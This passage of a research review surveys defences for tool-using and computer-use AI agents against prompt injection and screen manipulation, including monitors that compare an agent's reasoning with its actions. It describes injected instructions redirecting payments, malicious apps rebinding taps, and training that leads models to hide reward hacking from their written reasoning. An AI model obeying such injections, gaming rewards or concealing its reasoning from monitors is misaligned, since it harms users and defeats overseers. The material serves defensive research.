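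The problem was the automatic approval of identical calls. Of 240 unauthorised calls, 138 matched the second run exactly and were approved without review, compared with 70 of the authorised calls. The judging model blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones, but it reviewed fewer unauthorised calls.

AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents complete 14 natural tasks. With misleading text present, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and in two of 70 with it. The agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorised one.

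The researchers also found that, in the version they tested, the agent's next group of tool calls skipped the check after some blocks. This fault affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls. Most were harmless, but two produced the unauthorised outcome. A correction loop therefore needs to check the new action as carefully as the first.

### Stating what the user authorised

APEX tries to solve the Alice problem by writing down the user's authorisation before the agent reads any untrusted content. The resulting contract lists the permitted actions and where the value of each argument may come from but, unlike a trusted plan, doesn't fix the order of the steps. For Alice, it might allow one payment to the account number that the address book returns under her name.

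When the agent proposes a payment, APEX retrieves the recorded result of the lookup and checks that the number matches. A number from an injected note would fail this check, even if the same address book returned the note. APEX also substitutes unique markers for some untrusted values that the task doesn't need. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information the contract didn't allow.

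The researchers compared APEX with other defences on AgentDojo, using the same model throughout:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 17.0% |
| Task Shield | 43.3% | 0.3% |
| MELON | 51.6% | 0.6% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 0% |

Task Shield and MELON stopped nearly all the attacks here, but they also prevented a large share of the legitimate work. In a second set of tests, where the attacker supplied extra tools, about 14% of attacks succeeded against each of them and none succeeded against APEX. On a subset of those cases, refining the injections raised the success rate against MELON from 12.5% to 29.5%, while APEX again stopped every attack.

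APEX still depends on a correct reading of the request. An ambiguous request may produce a contract that blocks legitimate work, and a request such as "do the tasks in this e-mail" can't become a contract in advance because the permitted actions are in the e-mail. The doctored invoice attack also succeeds, because the contract allows the agent to take the account number from the invoice. *APEX* treats such harm as a gap in the user's own authorisation that would need a further rule, such as a check against earlier payments.

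### Tracing an attack after an incident

An investigator can make the same comparison after an incident. AgentTracer, a tool built by Yao and colleagues, starts from a suspicious event, such as a deleted file, and works backwards through the agent's logs to find where the attack entered.

In one example, the user asks an agent to download a program from a website and upload it to a code repository. Instructions on the download page make the agent register the attacker's login key, read some e-mails, verify an account and clear its own memory while it continues the upload. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory still needs to find the login key, because the attacker could still use it.

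AgentTracer first finds the user request that preceded the event and ignores the rest of the log. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each tool call to the information that prompted it. It then uses a table of common operations to work out what the request authorised. Sending a file, for instance, usually requires finding and reading it first. AgentTracer then traces the unauthorised calls back from the event. If they end at outside content, such as the download page, it reports that content as the source of an injection.

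The table of operations also allows limited delegation. If the user says "pay the bill in bill.txt", the file may supply the payee and the amount but can't add new tasks, so a deposit demanded in the file would be unauthorised.

Yao and colleagues hid records of successful attacks among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer identified the exact log entry where the injection entered in 94% of 600 tests. When the researchers replaced its detailed account of the user's authorisation with a model that judged each call directly against the request, accuracy on a sample of 100 attacks fell from 91% to 64%.

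They also tested the comparison on 100 attack-free runs, where it flagged 38 of the 394 steps. On inspection, 25 of these were real departures from the request that the agent had made on its own, and 13 were false alarms, or 3.5% of the legitimate steps. AgentTracer avoids blaming an injection for the agent's own mistakes by requiring a trail that leads back to outside content.

MELON and AttriGuard can't work from a log alone, because they have to run the agent again. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model to read a finished log and label each step as harmless, the entry point of an injection, hijacked, or an injection that the agent resisted. The model found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked runs and raised no alarm on any of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted. But a language model had generated all the runs, and a simple lookup could tell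 attacked runs from harmless ones with 86% accuracy by exploiting regularities in the invented people and organisations. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that their model may have benefited from these regularities too.

AgentTracer needs logs that include the agent's reasoning, which it uses to link tool calls. When Yao and colleagues linked the calls by their order instead, its accuracy in finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74%, because an agent may alternate between the user's task and the attacker's. The tool works less well for agents that don't write down their reasoning, and it can make wrong links if the written reasoning doesn't reflect why the agent acted.

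## Comparing the agent's stated reasoning with its action

A monitor can also ignore the user's request and check whether the agent does what it just wrote it would do. If the agent wrote "I'll click Pay", the monitor checks whether it then clicked Pay. This avoids the hardest judgement in the previous comparisons, such as deciding whether a deposit is part of paying a plumber.

Comparing an agent's stated reasoning with its action can catch a command that someone altered after the model produced it, but it misses injections that persuade the agent. Agents that haven't been hijacked also act against their stated reasoning, and the more often they do, the weaker a mismatch is as evidence of hijacking.

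### From a sentence to a click

Reasoning is prose and a command is a position or a string, so the monitor has to turn the prose into something it can compare. Suppose the agent has filled in the payment form and writes "The details are correct, so I'll click Pay", followed by the command `click(612, 540)`. The comparison goes like this:

1. The monitor extracts the action that the reasoning implies. Here the type is a click, the target is the Pay button, and there is no text to type.
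2. It finds the target on the current screen, using the accessibility tree or a model that reads screenshots. The button might fill the rectangle from (570, 520) to (650, 560).
3. It compares the types. A scroll or a keystroke would be a mismatch.
4. It compares the targets by checking whether the click lands inside the rectangle.
5. If the command types text, it compares that text with what the reasoning announced.

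The last step is simple if the agent has written out the account number. If the agent wrote only "I'll enter the account number from the invoice", the monitor also has to read the invoice. If it wrote "I'll continue with the form", the monitor has nothing to compare with the number the agent entered.

Extracting the action from the reasoning is the hard part. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2025) automates this with AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a model trained to operate phones. The extractor takes the reasoning, the screenshot and any history, and predicts the most likely action. It needs the screenshot because agents write phrases such as "the confirm button below", which are ambiguous without the screen. An attacker who controls part of the screen can therefore try to mislead both the agent and the extractor. Even without an attack, the extractor may make mistakes, such as predicting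 the action it would take itself instead of the one the reasoning describes.

### Execution gaps and reasoning gaps

Dong and colleagues applied the extractor to three collections of phone tasks that record the correct action at every step. At step *n*, let *c*ₙ be the agent's reasoning, *f*(*c*ₙ) the action it implies, *a*ₙ the action the agent chose and *g*ₙ the correct action. Over *N* steps, the execution gap (EG) and the reasoning gap (RG) are

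EG = (1/*N*) Σ 𝟙[*f*(*c*ₙ) = *g*ₙ and *a*ₙ ≠ *g*ₙ]

RG = (1/*N*) Σ 𝟙[*f*(*c*ₙ) ≠ *g*ₙ and *a*ₙ = *g*ₙ],

where 𝟙[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The execution gap is the share of steps on which the agent described the right action and then took a wrong one. The reasoning gap is the share on which it took the right action after describing a wrong one. The results for GUI-Owl-7B, a small open agent, on a set of tasks called AndroidControl look like this:

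| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning implies the right action | 60.5% | 12.3% (execution gap) |
| Reasoning implies a wrong action | 4.7% (reasoning gap) | 22.5% |

A monitor in use doesn't have the correct action to compare against, so it can only check whether *f*(*c*ₙ) = *a*ₙ. It would raise an alarm at every execution gap and every reasoning gap, and at the steps in the bottom right corner where the reasoning and the action are wrong in different ways. The rate of such mismatches for GUI-Owl-7B is therefore between 17% and 40%. Across all 18 combinations of agent and task collection in the detailed results, the two gaps add up to between 10% and 25%. If the extractor is right, the true mismatch rate is at least that sum.

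Dong and colleagues compared versions of the agent UI-TARS with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They report that both gaps shrank as the model grew, but that execution gaps still exceeded 10% in the largest version. I would treat the 10% figure as a rough indication, because it is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, which put two 7-billion-parameter versions at about 9% on the same tasks.

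The extractor's own errors are a bigger worry. To check the extractor, the researchers had pairs of human annotators judge 1,800 sampled steps. They discarded 369 steps on which the two annotators disagreed or at least one could not decide, often because the recorded answer was wrong or the reasoning was badly incomplete. On the rest, the extractor agreed with the annotators between 77% and 94% of the time, depending on the agent and the tasks. It was therefore wrong about as often as the agents appeared to contradict themselves, even with the hardest cases excluded.

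Some of the gaps are also harmless. In one example, the agent wrote that it would click the back button in a news app, then pressed the phone's own back key. That was the correct action, but the step counts as a reasoning gap because the action's type differed from the one in the reasoning. A monitor could avoid these false alarms with a hand-written list of equivalent actions, but two ways of going back don't always lead to the same page.

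### A more careful extractor

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GUIEvalKit, a toolkit for testing phone agents. The paper uses a vote to decide which action an agent's reasoning implies. Three models each read the reasoning and choose an action 32 times. Each model's most frequent choice is its vote, and the method compares the agent's action with the consensus of the three.

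On a hand-picked test set, the vote caught 309 of 324 contradictory steps (95%) and wrongly flagged 51 of 324 consistent ones (16%). Qu and colleagues then ran it on 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B, where it flagged 2,493, or 25%. The true share of contradictory steps, *p*, is probably much lower. If the method makes errors at the same rates as on the test set,

0.954*p* + 0.157(1 − *p*) = 0.249,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.12. On that assumption, slightly more than half of the flagged steps were consistent, and the vote had misread them.

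Even so, the flags helped identify errors. The agent's action was correct on 18% of the flagged steps and 74% of the others. A mismatch between reasoning and action is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but these tests had no attacker, so the agent made these errors on its own.

Qu and colleagues also sorted 108 of the inconsistent cases by what differed:

| What differed | Cases | Example |
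|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 66 (61%) | The agent writes that it will scroll, then clicks |
| Target | 40 (37%) | The agent writes "Pay", then clicks the button below it |
| No valid action | 2 (2%) | The command has no effect |

(The examples are invented.) The 40 cases with the wrong target are the most difficult for intrusion detection, because they look just like clicks redirected by an attacker. Someone tampering with a payment would presumably keep the type of action and change where the agent clicks or what it types. A monitor could therefore give less weight to differences in action type, which would remove most of these false alarms. The breakdown has no separate category for typed text, so it doesn't show how often an agent that hasn't been hijacked states one account number and enters another. This would be useful to know, because models can copy a number correctly much more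 easily than they can hit a small button, so an altered number might be one of the few mismatches that rarely happen by accident.

All these agents are open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and today's leading agents probably contradict themselves less often. But a monitor checks every step, so even a low rate of contradictions adds up over a long task.

### Stating the decision in a fixed form

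A game with only a few possible moves makes it easier to see how much of a measured gap comes from the way the decision is extracted. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models play Texas Hold'em poker. A model first reasons in prose, then states its decision on a separate line, such as `DECISION: raise`, and finally outputs the move that the game carries out. Wang compared the move with the decision in two ways. One program searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read the `DECISION` line.

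| Model | Mismatch, from prose | Prose readable | Mismatch, from tag | Tag readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

The models almost always made the move they had announced. Searching their prose for the announced move produced mismatches because a player weighs several moves before choosing one. For example, if a model writes "I should raise, although a cautious player would say it's best to call", the program records the decision as a call.

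Searching for phrases is much cruder than the extractors used on phone agents, so the poker result doesn't mean that execution gaps are an illusion. It does show that a poor extractor can create a gap of a quarter where the real one is around 1%. A designer should therefore have the agent state its decision in a form that a program can read, instead of working it out from prose. For a computer-use agent, the line might look like this:

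`NEXT: click | button "Pay" | no text`

Ordinary software can then look up the Pay button in the accessibility tree and check whether the click lands on it. This check doesn't need a model to read the screen, so an injection has no model to mislead. However, an attacker's page could still fool the check by including a second button labelled "Pay".

Some agents already come close to this. Under its standard instructions, UI-TARS should end its reasoning with a one-sentence summary of the next action and its target. GUI-Owl writes a similar summary, but after the command. The order matters because a summary written after the command can just describe that command.

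A tag also has drawbacks. DeepSeek-Reasoner left it out of 38% of its responses, and a monitor that ignored those would leave many actions unchecked, which an attacker could exploit. The monitor would have to reject any command without a tag and ask the agent to try again. Poker also has only four moves, whereas a web page may have hundreds of targets, some without labels. The mismatch rate for clicks will probably be higher than 1% or 2%, because an agent can name the right button and still miss it.

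### The gap between the reasoning and the decision

The tag shows that the agent did what it decided, but the decision may not follow from the reasoning. To test this, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, the rule it was using and its decision. In one hand it estimated its chance at 42% and the required chance at 16.7%. Its stated rule was to raise whenever its estimated chance exceeded the required chance by more than five percentage points. Although this rule required a raise, the model decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength", and then called.

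Haiku broke its own rule like this in 218 of the 1,928 decisions that Wang could analyse (11%), and all but one of these violations were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the rate. Rule-breaking made up a much smaller share of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors than of Haiku's.

A hijacked agent could produce the same pattern. It might reason about the plumber's £180 invoice for a paragraph, write a tag that announces a £900 payment, and then make that payment. Because the tag and the command would agree, the monitor could detect the mismatch only by comparing the tag with the reasoning before it, which requires a model that can follow an argument. The direction of the errors might help. If the mistakes of an agent that hasn't been hijacked nearly always make it hesitate or go back, a mistake that moves money is more suspicious. But nobody has shown that computer-use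 agents' mistakes are as predictable as Haiku's were in poker.

### Whether a hijacked agent's reasoning gives it away

Even when the reasoning and the action agree, a monitor that knows what the user asked for may be able to detect a hijack from the reasoning. There is good evidence that reading the reasoning helps detect a related problem, reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a loophole instead of doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that in coding tasks, a monitor that read the model's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs.

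An agent facing an injection, unlike one exploiting a loophole, may not have decided what to do when the monitor checks it. In Jia and colleagues' replayed runs, reasoning lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's variation that was already fixed at the time of reading from 91% to 62%. The drop was largest in the travel tasks, from 90% to 35%.

The effect of reasoning also depended on the wording of the attack. The 91% and 62% come from injections that posed as messages from the user, so the agent had to weigh two requests that both seemed legitimate. When the injection told the agent to ignore all previous instructions, reasoning lowered the figure on the banking tasks only from 94% to 88%, although the agent reasoned for about as long. The share of variation fixed at reading without reasoning also differed between models, and was only 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the banking tasks.

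To find out when the rest of the decision forms, Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway and had the agent continue four times from the cut. If all four continuations end the same way as the original run, the decision had probably formed by then. For Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks, the share of all variation already decided rose like this:

| Reasoning written so far | Variation already decided |
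|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 70% | 87% |

At least in these runs, changing the agent's written reasoning changes what it does, so the reasoning helps determine the action rather than only justifying it afterward. A monitor that reads the reasoning as the agent writes it can therefore, in principle, predict the action before the agent takes it.

### Weak and strong monitors

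Jia and colleagues tested whether real monitors can do this. They paired runs that started from the same point, one in which the agent obeyed and one in which it resisted, and measured how often the monitor scored the obedient run higher. Guessing would achieve 50%, and so would a monitor that measures only how dangerous the situation is, because both runs share the same situation. The best possible result, estimated from the continuations, was 78% on the banking tasks after 30% of the reasoning.

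At that point, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning did no better than chance. Across all the tests, they fell 9 to 28 points short of the best possible result. DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning reached 74%. It and the other two strong monitors, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were mostly so close to the best possible result that the difference was not significant.

The weak monitors missed some hijackings even when the agent's reasoning contained evidence of them. After 33 pieces of reasoning from halfway through the banking runs, the agent obeyed the injection in the original run and in all four continuations. Both weak monitors gave low scores to nine of these, although seven of the nine discussed the injection. In one, the agent mistook the injected text for a note from the user and wavered between the user's task and the injected one before redirecting a scheduled payment to the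 attacker.

The researchers cut the shortfall of DeepSeek without reasoning on the banking tasks from 22–25 points to 8–11 simply by asking it to predict the agent's next tool call before giving a score. This is the same step as extracting the implied action, and it seems to help because it makes the monitor commit to a prediction of the agent's next action.

These figures make the monitors that read reasoning look better than they would in practice, because Jia and colleagues gave them the injected instruction and asked whether the agent would carry it out. A monitor on a user's computer would first have to find the injection, or recognise the attacker's goal without seeing the injection.

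Monitors that read the agent's reasoning can miss an injection that the reasoning never mentions. This happened in the banking run described earlier. While looking for last month's bill, the agent concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It then changed the account password, as the injection instructed, and so did all four continuations. Every monitor that read the reasoning gave the run a score near zero. An agent that discusses an injection also doesn't necessarily obey it. Nearly half of the runs that resisted discussed the injection too, so a monitor that flagged every mention would flag many agents that were about to resist.

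Jia and colleagues got the best early warnings by simulating the agent's next actions. Their lookahead monitor continues the agent several times from its partial reasoning and has another model judge the resulting tool calls. With GPT-5 as the judge, it came within one to four points of the best possible result without being given the injection, and it scored the password run as a near-certain hijack. But it needs several extra runs of the agent at each check. If the attack takes more than one step, it also needs a safe copy of the environment, which is hard to build for a real bank's website.

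Waiting for the actual tool call was more accurate still, with GPT-5 and Claude ranking the runs correctly 97% to 100% of the time. Jia and colleagues object that this leaves no time to intervene, but a monitor that holds back each call until it has checked it, as PlanGuard does, doesn't need advance warning. I therefore doubt that predicting the decision from half-finished reasoning is worthwhile for agents that call tools.

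These results may not apply to computer-use agents. All the experiments used tool calls that include the recipient and the amount, but a click such as `click(612, 540)` includes neither. The reasoning may be the only text that explains the click's purpose. A monitor of clicks could therefore gain more from the reasoning than these experiments suggest, but it would also perform worse when the reasoning is vague or misleading.

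### Rewarding agreement between thought and action

If honest agents contradicted themselves less often, a mismatch would be better evidence of an attack. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, tried to train for this. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same step several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt received the reward

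*r* = 0.85 *R*ₐ + 0.15 *R*ₜ.

*R*ₐ measures how well the action matches the correct one, while *R*ₜ measures whether it matches the agent's own reasoning. A set of rules gives each attempt an agreement score *s* between −1 (contradiction) and 1 (agreement), and *R*ₜ = (*s* + 1)/2. Vague reasoning gets a neutral score, so the agent can't earn the full reward by writing something that fits any action.

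Hu and colleagues tested the agent on ordinary phone tasks and on "trap" steps, where they had covered or altered part of the screen, or changed the instruction, so that the original action no longer made sense. The agent was supposed to go back or stop. A first stage of training on examples of traps raised the share of trap steps it handled correctly from 13.9% to 71.2%, and a second stage with the agreement reward raised it to 80.2%. Without that reward, an otherwise identical second stage reached 78.6%, or about 11 fewer of the 677 trap steps, but success on ordinary steps was slightly higher, at 66.4% rather than 65.6%. Such small differences could be chance, and they concern whether the action was right, not whether it agreed with the reasoning.

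A model can earn the agreement reward by acting on its reasoning or by writing reasoning that fits whatever it was going to do anyway. The rules only compare the stated reasoning with the action, so both approaches earn the same reward.

How much this matters depends on the attack. Even a caption is useful against a router that alters the command afterwards, because if the agent honestly names the plumber's account, the caption won't match a payment to somebody else. A monitor can also use a caption such as "I'll pay the £900 deposit" to identify what the click does and compare that with the user's request. But the caption doesn't show why the agent chose that action. A monitor couldn't follow the decision as the agent made it, and a tool such as AgentTracer, which uses the reasoning to trace an action back to the page that prompted it, would have less information to work with.

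Ordinary training can also make an agent's stated reasoning a less reliable guide to its actions. AgentCPM-GUI-8B was the most accurate agent that Dong and colleagues tested on a set of Chinese apps, with 91% of its actions correct. But its reasoning gap there was 8.1%, compared with 2% to 3% for the other agents. Dong and colleagues suspect that training on Chinese apps taught it shortcuts that map screens directly to actions.

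### Penalties that teach a model to leave things out

Penalising what the model writes is riskier than an agreement reward, which leaves the model free to write about anything. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

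During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a perfect reader of the reasoning could have caught 89% of the hacks at the start but only 64% by the end. The drop in mentions would have made the problem seem to be going away. In a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

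Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its graders in about 8% of training episodes, in at least the second incident of this kind at the company. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

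Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not stop training from changing it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes how a penalty on the final answer alone can also affect the reasoning. Suppose training penalises a certain word in the answer. The model's reasoning influences the answer that follows, so reasoning that avoids the word makes an answer without it more likely. Training then reinforces that reasoning too.

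Neither case involved a hijacked agent, but developers train agents to resist injections, and the same thing could happen during that training. If a grader reads the reasoning and marks the agent down for writing "The e-mail tells me to pay a deposit, so I will", the agent can improve its score either by refusing to pay or by paying and writing only "I'll complete the payment". An agent that learned to leave the e-mail out of its reasoning would be harder to detect than one with no such training.

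An attacker may not need a flaw in the training. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. An injection could ask such a model to carry out a step without mentioning it. Even without such an instruction, models leave out things that influenced their answers. Wang describes earlier experiments in which researchers planted misleading cues in questions, and models followed the cues without mentioning them in their explanations.

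A developer can check for this loss by repeating Google's measurement on injections: run the same attacks on the agent before and after each round of training, and count how many of the successful ones its reasoning mentions. If the attack success rate falls but the reasoning omits a growing share of the successful attacks, the agent has become safer on its own but harder to monitor through its reasoning.

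## Comparing the intended click with its effect on screen

Suppose the agent decides to click Pay, but another window opens over the button before the click lands. That window receives the click, even though the request, plan, reasoning and command are all consistent. Detecting this mismatch requires comparing the intended click with the screen.

### The gap between observation and action

The agent doesn't watch the screen while its model is choosing an action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds from screenshot to click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. For phone agents, *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task.

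Better software can shorten the delay between the screenshot and the click. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, cut the median response time of a 27-billion-parameter model by 85.5%, mainly by avoiding repeated calls to the model. Monitors such as DeAction lengthen the delay by running checks before the click, which gives the screen more time to change.

### An old flaw in a new place

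Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may access a file, then opens the file by name. If an attacker makes the name point to a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. Programmers avoid this by opening the file first and working through a fixed reference to it, or by using a single operation that both checks and opens it.

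Screen coordinates have the same weakness as the file name. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, state the condition formally for web pages. Let *s*ᶜ be the state of the page when the agent observes it, *s*ᵘ its state when the action takes effect, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The flaw occurs when

*s*ᶜ ≠ *s*ᵘ and Bind(*a*, *s*ᶜ) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*ᵘ).

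If an advertisement loads at the bottom of the bank's page, only the first part holds, and the click still lands on Pay. If the advertisement pushes the button down and takes its place, both parts hold.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents, and all of them failed on some changing pages. Seven of the agents click at coordinates, so they could hit the wrong element when the layout moved. The other three select an element by its identity, so layout changes did not redirect their clicks, but they still acted on outdated prices and expired login codes. Browsers offer no general way to freeze a page while an agent decides.

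### Notifications, windows and altered pages

Xu tested three kinds of change on a desktop: a notice that appears over the screen, a hidden window that comes to the front over the button, and a web page that changes what a click does while looking the same. The table shows how often each change redirected the agent's click without a defence.

| Change during the gap | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
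|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen notice | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Switched window | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| Altered web page | 100% | 91% | 100% |

Xu placed the window where Claude usually clicks. Qwen3.6-plus clicks slightly lower, so its 0% doesn't mean that it is safer. Two smaller notices, a banner in the corner and a warning dialog, never redirected Claude's click in 90 trials.

These attacks require a malicious program or browser extension already running on the user's computer. A program with that much access can often do harm without an agent, for example by deleting the user's files.

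### Action rebinding on Android

An attacker gains more from an agent on a phone, because Android keeps apps separate. An ordinary app can't send text messages or press buttons in a shopping app, but an agent that operates the whole phone can. Qian and colleagues describe an action rebinding attack, in which a malicious app uses the agent to get around this separation.

In one example, a user asks the agent to write a note in a malicious notes app. The app shows an ordinary button for creating a note, and the agent decides to tap it. While the agent is thinking, the app brings a shopping app to the front, with a purchase button in the same position, so the tap buys something. A tap can also hit the wrong button by accident. If a phone call comes in, a tap meant to send a message may answer the call.

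Qian and colleagues tested six agents, and redirecting a single tap always worked. The malicious app needed no permissions that Android classes as dangerous, and none of the 67 scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged it. The researchers could also chain several redirected taps, because an agent that lands in the wrong app tends to go back and try again.

Confirmation dialogs were harder to get past. The agents refused to confirm an unexpected deletion in 59 of 60 trials, but they confirmed it in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first displayed a false reason for deleting files. Getting that confirmation depends on deceiving the model, so a monitor that knows the user's request might catch it. The first redirected tap involves no deception about the task, so a monitor that judges the agent's reasoning would find that reasoning correct.

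### Pre-execution UI state verification

One way to detect a redirected click is to look at the screen afterwards and ask whether the expected thing happened. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as an additional safeguard, but a model has to judge the result, and by then the payment may have gone through. Xu's defence, pre-execution UI state verification (PUSV), tests the screen just before the click instead. It takes a new screenshot, compares it with the one the agent used, and cancels the click if any of three checks fails:

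1. **The target.** PUSV compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the intended click. It uses structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, and cancels the click below 0.92.
2. **The whole screen.** Outside that square, PUSV counts the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. It cancels the click if they make up more than 0.2% of the total.
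3. **The list of windows.** PUSV asks the operating system which windows exist and cancels the click if a new one has a word such as "security" or "warning" in its title.

On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the 0.2% limit is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide, which is roughly the size of a desktop icon.

Xu ran the defence with Claude Opus 4.6 against the same attacks:

| Attack | Trials | Clicks cancelled | Check responsible |
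|---|---|---|---|
| Corner banner | 45 | 45 | Whole screen |
| Warning dialog | 45 | 45 | Whole screen |
| Full-screen notice | 45 | 45 | Target (30), whole screen (15) |
| Switched window | 45 | 45 | Target |
| Altered web page | 45 | 1 | Whole screen, by chance |

In the paper's main result, PUSV stopped the attack in all 180 trials, which covered the notices and the switched windows. The checks added less than 0.1 seconds per click. The window list caught nothing the other two checks missed. It didn't reveal the switched window, because that window was already on the list while it was hidden.

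Half of the 180 trials used the banner or the dialog, which had not redirected any clicks even when no defence was running. In the banner trials, nothing covered the intended target, so the clicks that PUSV cancelled would have landed in the right place.

### Altered web pages and the remaining gap

An attack that altered the web page succeeded against PUSV in 44 of 45 trials because the page looked the same before and after the change. In the remaining trial, an ordinary browser animation caused PUSV to cancel the click.

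A monitor can detect more by reading the page's structure. Jiang and colleagues built one that has the browser report when elements are added or removed, and when text, size or selected attributes such as link addresses change. If the browser reports any of these changes after the agent observes the page, the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user. It prevented every failure in 14 test cases, each run ten times, and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference.

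Xu proposes a similar check as a fourth layer for PUSV, but Jiang and colleagues did not test their check on Xu's altered page. Their check also ignores some changes as cosmetic and can't detect a desktop window that opens in front of the browser.

Neither defence closes the gap completely, because the screen can still change between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds. Suppose the agent's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from *a* to *b* seconds, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds. An attacker who changes the page at one chosen moment then succeeds with a probability of at most

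*w*/(*b* − *a*),

as long as *w* is smaller than *b* − *a*. With thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds, this is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, the attack worked in two of 1,000 attempts with a fixed delay and three of 1,000 with a random one. These figures are for a web page that has to guess when the agent will act. A malicious program on the same computer might be able to observe when the check runs.

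### What the zero false positives rest on

Xu also reports that PUSV raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, which were separate from the 180 attack trials in the main result. That is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 9.5% (the 95% upper confidence bound, if the trials resemble independent draws). Xu had also set the limits using measurements from a clean Ubuntu desktop, where little moves except the clock and the cursor.

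The altered-page trials happen to provide better evidence. The attack changed nothing visible, so any alarm must have had an ordinary cause. There was one such alarm in 45 trials for each of the three models, or 2.2% overall. In the trial with Claude, the animation had changed 0.4% of the pixels, twice the limit. This was on a simple checkout page, and many real pages move more:

- **Notifications.** The fake corner banner changed 1.1% of the pixels. A genuine notification of that size would also cancel the click, even if it appeared far from the target.
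- **Loading pages.** On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues found an advertisement that appears after the page seems ready. If the agent takes its screenshot before then, PUSV would probably cancel its next click.
- **Animations.** The eBay and Amazon homepages have panels that rotate through promotions. A large panel changes far more than 0.2% of the screen each time.

It is unclear how often this would happen in everyday use, but *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) provides a rough indication. Li and Shi's software captured an extra image whenever at least 1% of the pixels had changed since the last one, which is five times PUSV's threshold. This happened in about 28% of steps on tasks chosen for their moving content. On 50 tasks with static pages, the software captured only seven extra images in total. The comparison is loose because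 Li and Shi's interval also includes the effects of the agent's own actions, unlike PUSV's.

A proper test of false alarms would need the kinds of disturbance that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected in *RealGUINoise*. Their test environment reproduces 42 of them, including pop-ups, slow rendering and incoming calls. It measures how agents cope with these, but not how common they are.

A designer could avoid many false alarms by checking only the area around the target, so that a notification in the corner would not trigger one. In Xu's trials, this check would still have caught every switched window, but it missed 15 of the 45 full-screen notices.

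A changed screen is a good reason to delay a click, but weak evidence that someone has hijacked the agent. If an advertisement has covered the button, for example, the agent should not click, so an alarm is useful even though there is no attacker.

### What to do after an alarm

The obvious response to an alarm is to take a new screenshot and let the agent decide again. Chen and Wang tested this on screens that changed without an attacker, using the model Qwen3.8-27B. They compared it with keeping the original action and with updating only the click position or the typed code. The table shows the number of successes in 100 trials.

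| Change while the model is deciding | Keep the action | Decide again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

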